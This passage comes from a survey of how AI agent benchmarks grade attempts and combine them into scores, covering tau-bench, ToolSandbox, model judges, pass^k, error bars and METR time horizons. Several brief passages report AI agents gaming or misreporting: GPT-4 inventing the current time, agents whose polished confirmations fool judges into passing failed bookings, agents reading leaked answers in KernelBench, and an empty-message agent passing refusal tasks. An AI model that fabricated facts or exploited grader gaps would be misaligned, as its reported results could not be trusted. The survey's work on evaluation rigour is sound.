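Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is otherwise 0. The second check only searches for strings, so in the water-bottle task, an agent that swapped the two savings when telling the customer about them would still pass if it made the right return. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by making a return without the customer's confirmation.

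A database comparison lets the agent reach the result in any way it likes, but accepts only one result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a tau2-bench flight-booking task and came up with a better solution for the customer than the expected one. The grader failed it. (The airline might have agreed with the grader.)

Assertions test only the conditions that the benchmark's designers specified. Tau2-bench's telecom domain uses only assertions to score an attempt, so an agent that restores a phone's signal passes even if it also changes something no assertion covers. Assertions can also test requirements that the task never stated. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location.

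Checking the agent's actions against a list can catch a missing identity check, which may leave no trace in the database. Tau2-bench (Barres et al.) also has this option, which checks that every call in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the episode but ignores extra calls. AgentOrca checks order more strictly, using a graph of prerequisites.

Many benchmarks combine several graders. To score an agent handling a refund request, Anthropic suggests checking the database, requiring certain tool calls, limiting the conversation to ten turns and having a model assess whether the agent showed empathy. A developer can require the agent to pass every check, or give each check a weight and set a threshold for the total. If the agent must pass every check, adding graders makes wrong attempts less likely to pass but correct attempts more likely to fail, since one mistaken grader is enough to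 fail them.

### Partial credit in InterCode

InterCode's success rate counts only perfect scores, but its graders first calculate a reward between 0 and 1. For Python, this is the share of unit tests that the agent's function passes. For SQL, Yang and colleagues compare A, the records from the agent's latest query, with G, the records from the reference query:

R = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G| × (τ + 1) / 2

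The first part is the number of records that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. The second part compares the order of the shared records using Kendall's tau (τ), which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. τ ranges from −1 to 1, so adding 1 and halving the result puts it between 0 and 1.

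Suppose the reference query returns four records, and the agent returns three of them plus a wrong one. The two lists share three of five distinct records, so the overlap is 3/5. If the three shared records are in the right order, the reward is 0.6. If two adjacent ones are swapped, one of the three pairs is in the wrong order and two are right, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The order score is then (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, and the reward is 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.4.

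The order score can outweigh everything else. An agent that returns all four records in reverse order has τ = −1 and gets zero, the same as for an error message, while one that returns only the first two records gets 0.5. That might be reasonable if the question asked for a ranking, but otherwise the grader is penalising a correct answer.

The Bash reward has three parts:

R = 0.34 × sim + 0.33 × (1 − erf(n)) + 0.33 × c

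The first, sim, measures how similar the agent's latest output is to the reference output, based on the words they share. The second depends on n, the number of file changes that the agent missed or made unnecessarily. The Gauss error function, erf, is 0 when n is 0 and rises quickly towards 1, so the first mistake lowers the score by 0.28 and the second by only another 0.05. The last, c, is the share of correct changes among the files that both the agent and the reference command changed. If there are no such files, c is 1.

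Yang and colleagues say they chose the weights arbitrarily, and some of the resulting scores are strange. If a task asks only for information, an agent that changes no files gets 0.66 even when its output has nothing in common with the right one. A Bash reward of 0.66 can therefore mean no progress. This matters because agents in the Try Again condition saw their reward after each turn.

### AgentBoard's progress rate

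Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, made partial credit a main result instead of a step towards a pass or fail. Their benchmark has 1,013 environments across nine kinds of task, including ALFWorld, WebArena, text adventures and spreadsheets. The progress rate after turn t, written r_t, has two versions. Where a program can compare the current state s directly with the goal g, as with a spreadsheet, it is the best match so far:

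r_t = max over i ≤ t of f(s_i, g)

Here f is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Most household and tool tasks have no obvious measure of similarity, so Ma and colleagues divided each goal into K subgoals by hand:

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ_k f(s_i, g_k)

In this version, f is 1 if the agent has met subgoal g_k and 0 if it hasn't. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises its progress from 0 to 0.25. (For the formula to work, the state has to include a record of subgoals already met, because an agent that has put the egg in the microwave is no longer holding it.)

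The subgoals count equally, so opening a fridge door is worth as much as washing the egg. They are also based on a particular way of doing the task. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems so that each had only one possible sequence of subgoals, although the agent could still take detours between them.

To check the progress rate, four of the paper's authors rated the progress in 60 episodes for each of eight kinds of task, without seeing the automatic scores. Their average ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 for every kind. However, the authors had also written the subgoals, so they may have shared an idea of progress that users wouldn't. The table shows average percentages for five of the models.

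| Model | Success rate | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b | 2.1 | 18.9 |
| Mistral-7b | 3.9 | 24.6 |
| CodeLlama-13b | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 7.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 | 47.9 | 70.0 |

Llama 2 and Mistral both failed almost every task, but Mistral made noticeably more progress. The larger CodeLlama model ranks above the smaller one on progress rate but below it on success rate. According to Ma and colleagues, the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" action on tool tasks, so it got credit for progress but not for success. They treat this as a reason to prefer the progress rate, which is less sensitive to such failures. A developer who needs an agent to finish its work could equally take it as a reason to prefer the success rate.

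On WebShop, a simulated online shop, models differed less in progress rate than in success rate, although Ma and colleagues also conclude that the progress rate is better for telling models apart. GPT-4 bought exactly the right product in 39.0% of the tasks and Lemur in 11.6%, but their progress rates were 76.5% and 71.8%. A product with most of the requested features earns most of the credit, and even a weak agent can usually find one.

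Later projects try to avoid writing matching rules for every task. *AgentBoard*'s method needs a program that recognises each subgoal, whereas *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) has a model judge compare the conversation with a list of grading notes. These notes can cover the agent's replies as well as its tool calls. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer. For each step, a model judge identifies which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether it was feasible at the time and whether the agent made progress on it. This is much harder than giving a single verdict, because an episode can have hundreds of steps and dozens of subgoals.

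### Milestones and forbidden events

The progress rate never falls, so an agent keeps its credit even if it later does damage. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) handles this by listing events that must happen, called milestones, and events that must not, called minefields. The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, most of them for a simulated phone.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has four milestones. It must turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, and then call the messaging tool correctly. Finally, the database must contain a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the expected text.

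The grader matches each milestone to a turn in the episode, keeping to any required order, and rates the match from 0 to 1. It averages these ratings and uses the matching that gives the highest average, score_M+. It calculates score_M− in the same way for the minefields. The final score is

score = score_M+ × I(score_M− = 0)

where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One forbidden event therefore wipes out all the credit. In another scenario, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so it should never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored zero.

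Within a milestone, the grader combines the ratings for separate fields with a geometric mean. If the text of a message is perfect (1) but the phone number is wrong (0), the geometric mean is √(1 × 0), or 0. An ordinary average would give half credit even though the message went to the wrong number.

In the refund task, paying the money to a different card would be an obvious minefield. But the task's author has to think of each forbidden event in advance, while comparing databases catches any unexpected change. Tau-bench compares the final databases and lets the agent look things up in any order, so Lu and colleagues aren't quite right to criticise it for accepting only one predetermined sequence of actions. The ToolSandbox approach gives more information about failures, though. In one episode, GPT-4o ran out of turns, but the milestones it reached showed that it had already fixed the phone's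 settings and found the current location. It failed mainly because it had spent too many turns on the settings.

Scoring in this detail takes a lot of work. One expert wrote each scenario and its milestones, a second tried to complete it in the agent's place, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with models. Lu and colleagues say the benchmark is hard to expand because it requires expert knowledge and repeated revision.

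### Half a refund

Partial credit is most useful when nearly every attempt fails. If two agents both score zero on a hard set of tasks, their success rates won't show that one fails at the first step and the other at the last. Anyone trying to improve a weak agent needs to know this, and so does anyone training an agent on its own attempts, because an agent can't learn from a reward that is always zero.

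But a user may get no benefit from partial progress. If the kettle refund is divided into five equal subgoals (verify the customer, find the order, check the policy, get confirmation and issue the money), an agent that completes the first four has made 80% progress, and the customer has received nothing. Partial completion can even be worse than doing nothing. The tau-bench agent that exchanged one item too soon used up the customer's only exchange. With two items and a subgoal for each, it would still have scored 50%.

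Converting partial credit into a pass or fail can still count an incomplete task as a success. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which uses ToolSandbox, follows earlier work in counting a scenario as a success if its score is above 0.55. In a scenario with four milestones, an agent could miss one entirely and pass with 0.75, even if the missed milestone was the refund the customer had requested.

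A strict success rate is a better main score for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, with partial credit reported separately to help explain failures. Partial credit makes more sense as a main score when each completed part is useful by itself, as when an agent fills in most of the cells in a spreadsheet correctly.

### How accurate model judges are

Model judges are popular because they can accept an unexpected solution or assess an explanation that has no single correct wording. They are also cheaper than human judges, but their mistakes make the benchmark's scores less accurate.

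*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with expert labels on 1,302 episodes from five web benchmarks. It measured precision, the share of a grader's passes that were real successes, and recall, the share of real successes that the grader passed. The last column below is recall divided by precision, which gives the number of episodes a grader passes for each real success.

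| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge built on Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 model judges, but about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures. The rules instead rejected 44% of the successful attempts and understated agents' success rate by a third. Switching from the rules to the GPT-4o judge would raise an agent's measured success rate by almost 80% without any change to the agent.

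Judges were especially poor at identifying unnecessary actions that could cause harm. When GPT-4o mini reported such a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time, so it would be little help in catching an agent that refunded the kettle but also cancelled another order.

Newer judges are more accurate, at least on phone tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labelled episodes. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple method did best, giving Gemini 3 Flash the instruction, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, although its lead over the runner-up could have been due to chance. Showing only the final screenshot lowered the simple method's accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

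Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of these episodes. The best judge's 90.9% is its agreement with a final label that the annotators settled by discussion, so it doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than a person. A single annotator's first answer might match that label more often than it matches another annotator's. The disagreements between annotators do show that some episodes are hard for anybody to grade.

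Other checks produced mixed results. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on tasks that depend on a user's preferences, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria. But in *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, one judge's scores averaged 0.83 across 128 episodes, compared with 0.70 from people. It passed 188 criteria that people had failed, while a judge that assessed the whole episode passed 79. GPT-5.4 was too strict, so a newer or larger model isn't automatically a better judge.

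Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that false passes matter more than false failures, because a false pass can put a broken agent into service, while a false failure only leads to another try. They worry that a judge will pass an agent that verifies the customer, explains its plan and ends with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. To make a judge harder to fool, they improved its written instructions using tau-bench episodes with known outcomes.

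The new instructions reduced a small judge's false-pass rate by a third, from 17.3% to 11.5%, though Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many false passes. The drop comes from three episodes, and the judge's overall agreement with the real outcomes didn't improve significantly.

Their argument also applies better to deciding whether to release an agent than to comparing several. In a benchmark, a judge that wrongly fails one agent's unusual solutions can rank that agent below a weaker one. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that a judge's overall accuracy was strongly associated with how well it ranked agents, while its precision was not.

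Giving the judge better evidence should reduce both errors. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, the judge receives a list of differences between the final database and the expected one, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of what happened. It still has to decide whether each difference matters, so it could ignore the harmless account note in the refund example.

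### Grading a state that a model infers

A database check requires a working database, which can take a lot of effort to build. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the comparison of final states but having a model infer the state.

Each of the 208 scenarios describes in writing what the customer wants and knows, what the company's records contain, and what the final state and the agent's behaviour should be. One model plays the customer and another produces the tools' replies. After every tool call, a third model reads the whole episode so far and writes down what the database would now contain. It records a change only if the tool reported success. At the end, a judge compares this "proxy state" and the conversation with the expected result.

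In the kettle example, the model would add a $40 refund to the proxy state after a successful call. If the call returned an error, the proxy state should stay the same, however confident the agent's final message was. This should make the judge harder to fool than one that reads only the transcript. However, the tools are simulated too, so a call that a real payment system would reject might succeed.

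The abstract claims that the judges agree with people more than 90% of the time. In the appendix, two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent had completed the goal in only 82.7% of a sample of 50 conversations. They agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether the simulated tools had invented facts, and in 94.7% on whether the simulated customer had. The three figures average 90.7%, which may be where the claim comes from. The 82.7% is a demanding measure, since it also counts cases where the experts disagreed with each other, so the judge may have agreed with each expert more often than that. (None of these percentages is possible with exactly 50 conversations, so the description of the sample must be wrong somewhere.)

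When Chuang and colleagues replaced their usual judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept GPT-5 for the simulation, the five agents' success rates fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5's success rate as an agent fell from 85.8% to 75.8%. The agents' ranking stayed the same, so the method may be good enough to choose between agents that are far apart. It is less suited to estimating how often an agent will succeed with real customers.

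## How attempts are combined into a score for the suite

A grader judges one attempt at one task. A benchmark may have hundreds of tasks, and the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a language model's output is usually partly random. To rank agents, a benchmark's designers have to combine these passes and failures into one or two numbers.

### At least one success, or success every time

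The simplest score is the share of all attempts that pass. Researchers who test code-writing models also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For tau-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. When k is 1, both equal the success rate.

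To estimate them, the experimenter runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts. Of these, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so for each task

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The suite's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose an agent tries four tasks four times each and succeeds 4, 3, 1 and 0 times:

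| Successes out of 4 | Single attempt | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

In the second row, three of the six pairs of attempts contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. No pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 1.

If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each task, its single-attempt score would still be 0.5, but pass^2 would be 0.25 and pass@2 would be 0.75. Here some tasks are much easier for the agent than others, which raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2.

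Which measure matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a success and discard the failures. A programmer with good tests can run an agent ten times and keep the version that works, but an airline can't do that when rebooking a passenger.

### Failures that cluster by task

When Shi and colleagues launched τ-Knowledge, the test with a bank's policy documents, the best agent passed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 25.5% chance of success, the agent would have passed only 0.4% of tasks four times in a row (0.255⁴). The real figure is about 22 times higher, so the agent's successes and failures must have clustered by task.

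Dividing the pass rate on all four attempts by the pass rate on one gives the chance that, if one attempt at a task passes, the other three do too. Here that chance is 36% (9.3/25.5). GPT-5.5 later scored higher, with 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four, and was also more consistent, with a 55% chance of repeating a success on all three other attempts.

GPT-4o's 61% on tau-bench's retail tasks fell to about 25% for success on all eight attempts, while equal chances would have given 2%.

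### Twenty attempts at every task

Four attempts are too few to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 99%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, covers retail, travel bookings, car insurance and internal support for staff at a bank and at a consulting firm. As in tau-bench, the user is simulated and the grader checks the final database.

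| Model | Single-attempt success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 401 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 462 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 360 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 476 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 453 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on single attempts, but Astra passed every attempt on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 passed at least one attempt on 116 more tasks than Astra. A company automating refunds would probably prefer Astra for the tasks it handles reliably, while Kimi-K3 looks better if someone can check each result and try again.

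Checking may be hard, though. Across 12 of the models, in 67% of failed attempts the agent had changed something and the last tool response contained no error. Someone who looked only for these signs would have accepted these attempts.

Kimi-K3's results also limit how many of the tasks could be impossible. It passed all but 31 of them at least once, so if the grader's passes are right, at least 476 can be done. Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed were therefore possible for some agent.

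Li, Ko and colleagues also publish a pass^20 percentage for each model, but the counts above are more reliable. For most models they calculated (c/20)^20 for each task, because the standard estimator gives zero to any task with a failure. This formula overestimates pass^20 on average. (In the four-task example, it would give a pass^2 of 0.41 instead of 0.375.) Claude Opus 5's figure of 47.53% matches 241/507, so it seems to come from the standard estimator. GPT-5.4's figure is 30.62%, although it passed all 20 attempts on only 128 of the 507 tasks (25.2%).

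Small error rates change a score much more when it combines 20 attempts than when it uses one. Thinkingbox counts a technical error, such as a lost connection, as a failure. If 1% of attempts hit such an error at random, an otherwise perfect agent would pass only 82% of tasks 20 times in a row (0.99²⁰). A grader that passes failed attempts by mistake inflates pass@k. If it did so 5% of the time, an agent that always fails would have a pass@20 of 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

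### Error bars

A suite's score depends partly on which tasks its designers happened to include and partly on how the attempts happened to go. Li, Ko and colleagues separate these two sources of uncertainty. In simpler notation, their formula for the variance of the score is

Var = (b + w/N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks and N is the number of attempts at each. The first term, b, measures how much the agent's true chance of success differs between tasks. The second, w, measures how much the results of single attempts at the same task vary, on average.

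More attempts reduce only the second term. With 20 attempts per task, Kimi-K3's standard error is 1.55 percentage points, down from about 2.2 with one. GPT-6 Astra's falls only from 2.19 to 2.03, because Astra tends to pass or fail the same tasks every time. Running Astra once on each of about 80 additional tasks would have reduced its standard error as much as the 19 extra attempts at each of the original 507. The extra attempts were still worthwhile because measuring reliability requires repeating the same task.

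Comparing two agents on the same tasks is easier, because the choice of tasks affects both. Claude Opus 5's 95% interval on Thinkingbox runs from 62.8% to 70.2%, and GPT-5.4's from 62.2% to 68.5%. Li, Ko and colleagues take the overlap to mean that the two scores are compatible. They are probably right, since the gap is only 1.1 points, but comparing the agents task by task would be a more sensitive test.

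Other studies have directly measured how much scores vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, ran eight agents three times each. An agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its score for the whole suite varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% and came first each time. Agents with closer scores, such as those in third and fourth place, sometimes swapped places.

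*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports standard deviations between runs of 0.5 to 1.4 points on one business platform and 1.9 to 2.2 on another. A success rate near 80% on its full set of 729 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead would mean little even if results didn't vary between runs.

Detecting a small improvement takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They estimated that it takes about nine runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. Halving the gain quadruples the runs needed because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

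Few researchers can afford 36 runs per task. *Mid-Harness* (2026) used three, citing the cost of repeating long episodes. Its agent took an average of one hour per attempt on the slowest task in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

A report of "four runs" should also make clear whether it gives the average or the best. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares the two for 76 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The best of four was higher in every case, but it can never be lower than the average, so the size of the gap is more informative. For a MiniMax model in the OpenCode harness, the gap was 19.4 points on a set of 45 software tasks.

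### Averaging over tasks or over datasets

When a suite contains several datasets, its designers can average over all the tasks, so that each task counts equally (the micro-average), or average the datasets' scores, so that each dataset counts equally (the macro-average). Thinkingbox has about 100 tasks in each of its five domains, so its two averages are nearly equal.

The combined score for Lemur's three partially observable benchmarks depends heavily on how they are weighted, because WebArena supplies 812 of the 1,046 tasks. If each benchmark counts equally, Lemur-Chat scores 29.0% and GPT-3.5 scores 20.1%. If each task counts equally, the scores are 13.9% and 12.1%, and Lemur-Chat's lead shrinks from 8.9 points to 1.7.

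An average also has to cover the same tasks for every model. GPT-4's impossibly high average in the human-feedback table by Xu and colleagues seems to include extra tasks, judging by their other published figures:

| Tasks | Number | GPT-4's score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 316 | 66.77% | 211 |
| Coding | 136 | 59.56% | 81 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 84.33% | 113 |
| All three | 586 | 69.11% | 405 |

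GPT-4's average matches a score over all 586 tasks, including ALFWorld, while the other models' averages match scores over only the 452 reasoning and coding tasks. This difference makes the other models look further behind GPT-4 than they were. GPT-4 passed 292 of the 452 reasoning and coding tasks, or 64.60%. Lemur-Chat scored 38.50% with comments, which is 26.1 points lower, but comparing the two models' averages gives a gap of 30.6 points.

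### One number for four kinds of task

Even a correctly calculated average can hide differences in what agents are good at. GPT-3.5 beat Lemur-Chat on Lemur's tool-use tasks by 36.7% to 31.6%, but lost to it on InterCode-CTF by 11% to 22% and on ALFWorld by 41.8% to 59.7%. MINT's removal of problems that GPT-3.5 found easy can't explain the reversal, because it lowered GPT-3.5's score on the tool-use tasks, where GPT-3.5 still won, and left ALFWorld unchanged. GPT-3.5 was also ahead on WebArena, the third partially observable benchmark, so the ranking can vary even among benchmarks of the same kind.

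Which model wins overall therefore depends on the weights. In a weighted average of the tool-use score and the macro-average for the three partially observable benchmarks, GPT-3.5 comes out ahead only if tool use gets more than about 64% of the weight. The results don't determine what the weight should be, and a developer building a research assistant could reasonably choose a different one from a developer building a household robot.

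One defence of a single score is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do in intelligence testing. Thinkingbox's results suggest that this depends on which models one compares. Across the 14 models in its main table, leaving out those that Li, Ko and colleagues trained themselves, the rankings on travel bookings and consulting-firm support have a correlation of 0.84. Among the six best models overall, it is −0.6. Of those six, Claude Opus 5 came first on consulting and last on bookings, while Kimi-K3 came last on consulting and second on bookings.

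Six models are too few to show that the two abilities conflict, and some of the gaps are within the margin of error. But a high correlation across all models can come mostly from the difference between strong and weak ones. So an overall score may be good enough to rule out Mistral-Large-3, which passed 4.7% of attempts, and still be a poor way to choose between the leaders. Combining the four kinds of task calls for the same caution, because such a correlation wouldn't justify treating tool use and exploration as one ability.

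### Harnesses, effort and cost

A score also depends on the harness and on how much compute the agent may use. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) varied both in *ShellBench* on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits a group. They based the tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task comes with 188 files, some outdated or contradictory.

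The first version, in November 2026, covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models. The December version covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses, with three effort settings and three attempts at each task. Agents passed 42.9% of individual attempts. They passed at least one of three attempts in 59.9% of cases and all three in 26.5%.

The best and worst of the 18 models that ran in every harness were typically 47.9 points apart within a single harness, while the best and worst harnesses for a single model were typically 8.3 points apart. The larger gap between models may partly reflect how many there were, since a range across 18 models tends to be wider than a range across five harnesses. Among the five best models, the gap between models was 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6. GPT-6 Astra came first in two harnesses, Claude Fable 5.2 in two others and GPT-6.1 Sol in the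 fifth, so a leaderboard that used only one harness could have ranked any of the three first.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, also changed the order. These are the percentages of attempts passed, averaged over the harnesses:

| Model | Lowest effort | Middle | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 63.5 |
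| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50.5 | 59.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fifth at the lowest reasoning effort setting and first at the highest. Its overall score of 58.8% is the average of its scores at the three settings, although a user would normally choose one. The settings also aren't equivalent between companies, so models may do different amounts of reasoning at the highest setting.

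Models whose success rates are too close to tell apart can still differ in cost. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, or about $0.31 per success. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10 each, or about $1.76 per success. Three attempts by Sol cost roughly half as much as one by Astra, so using Sol repeatedly could save money for anyone able to tell which attempt had worked. Koc and colleagues calculated these costs from list prices and the tokens each agent used, so the figures exclude grading and any discounts.

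Using more compute doesn't always improve results. On Thinkingbox's travel bookings, Claude Opus 5 processed roughly 500,000 tokens per attempt and passed 50% of attempts, while GPT-5.4 processed roughly 200,000 and passed 68%. Thinkingbox also limits the simulated user to ten replies after the opening request, and an agent that runs out of them gets no special credit. Thinkingbox's success rate therefore measures success within that limit, and is incomplete if reported without it.

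ShellBench's pass rate also reflects strict grading, since an attempt has to meet every requirement to pass. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. In 518 attempts, the only fault was that the agent hadn't cited all the required files. More seriously, 11.2% of the attempts across the suite that met every correctness requirement broke a safety requirement, such as keeping private information confidential.

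### Measuring in human time

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how far apart they are. Depending on the tasks, raising the success rate from 40% to 50% may take a small improvement on one suite and a much larger one on another.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to solve this by measuring tasks in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. The usual curve is logistic in the logarithm of time t:

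P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, the chance is 80% for tasks a quarter as long as the horizon and 20% for tasks four times as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to finish a 12-hour job. The horizon also doesn't show whether the model solves the same half of these tasks every time or solves each task half the time. pass^k measures that difference.

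Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

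Estimates of long horizons are also imprecise. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that many of the human completion times for those tasks were estimates, and that the best models were close to solving every task. If a model passes nearly all the tasks, its results provide little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half.

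The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the spread between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend, for example if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

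METR revised the measure in November 2026. The full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based on tasks that a program can check could keep rising even if models improved little at either task.

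## Faults that make scores misleading

People read a benchmark score as a sign of ability. A good score on tau-bench's airline tasks, for example, suggests that an agent can change bookings without breaking the airline's rules. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split that inference into two steps. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. It has *outcome validity* if the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Each condition can fail in two directions:

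| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| The task | KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, left the right answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them | WebArena's sites limited how many requests an agent could make, which stopped some agents from finishing |
| The grader | SWE-bench Verified's tests passed some incorrect repairs to software | OSWorld's grader looked for parts of web pages that had changed since its release |

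Scores are misleading if the agent can recall the answers from memory, even with a perfect grader, or if the tests accept wrong code, even when the task is well designed.

### An agent that does nothing

Some tau-bench customers ask for things that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In these tasks, the correct final database is the same as the starting one. They make up 38% of the airline set (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail set.

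An agent that sends only empty messages passes all the airline tasks in which it should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. The final database matches the target because the agent changed nothing, and a refusal usually doesn't require any particular information in the agent's messages. This agent therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks overall, higher than the 35% that Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o.

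Zhu and colleagues first present this as a failure of task validity and later list it among faults in the grader. Which label is right depends on what counts as success. If the agent only has to leave the booking alone, the grader is correct and the task is too easy. If the agent has to check the booking and tell the customer why the change isn't possible, the task is valid but the grader leaves most of this unchecked.

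One repair would be to pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the policy allows, and give credit only to an agent that handles both correctly. Dropping the refusal tasks would be a mistake, because an airline needs an agent that can refuse forbidden requests. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score wouldn't correct the problem either, because not every agent passes all the refusal tasks. GPT-4o scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of them.

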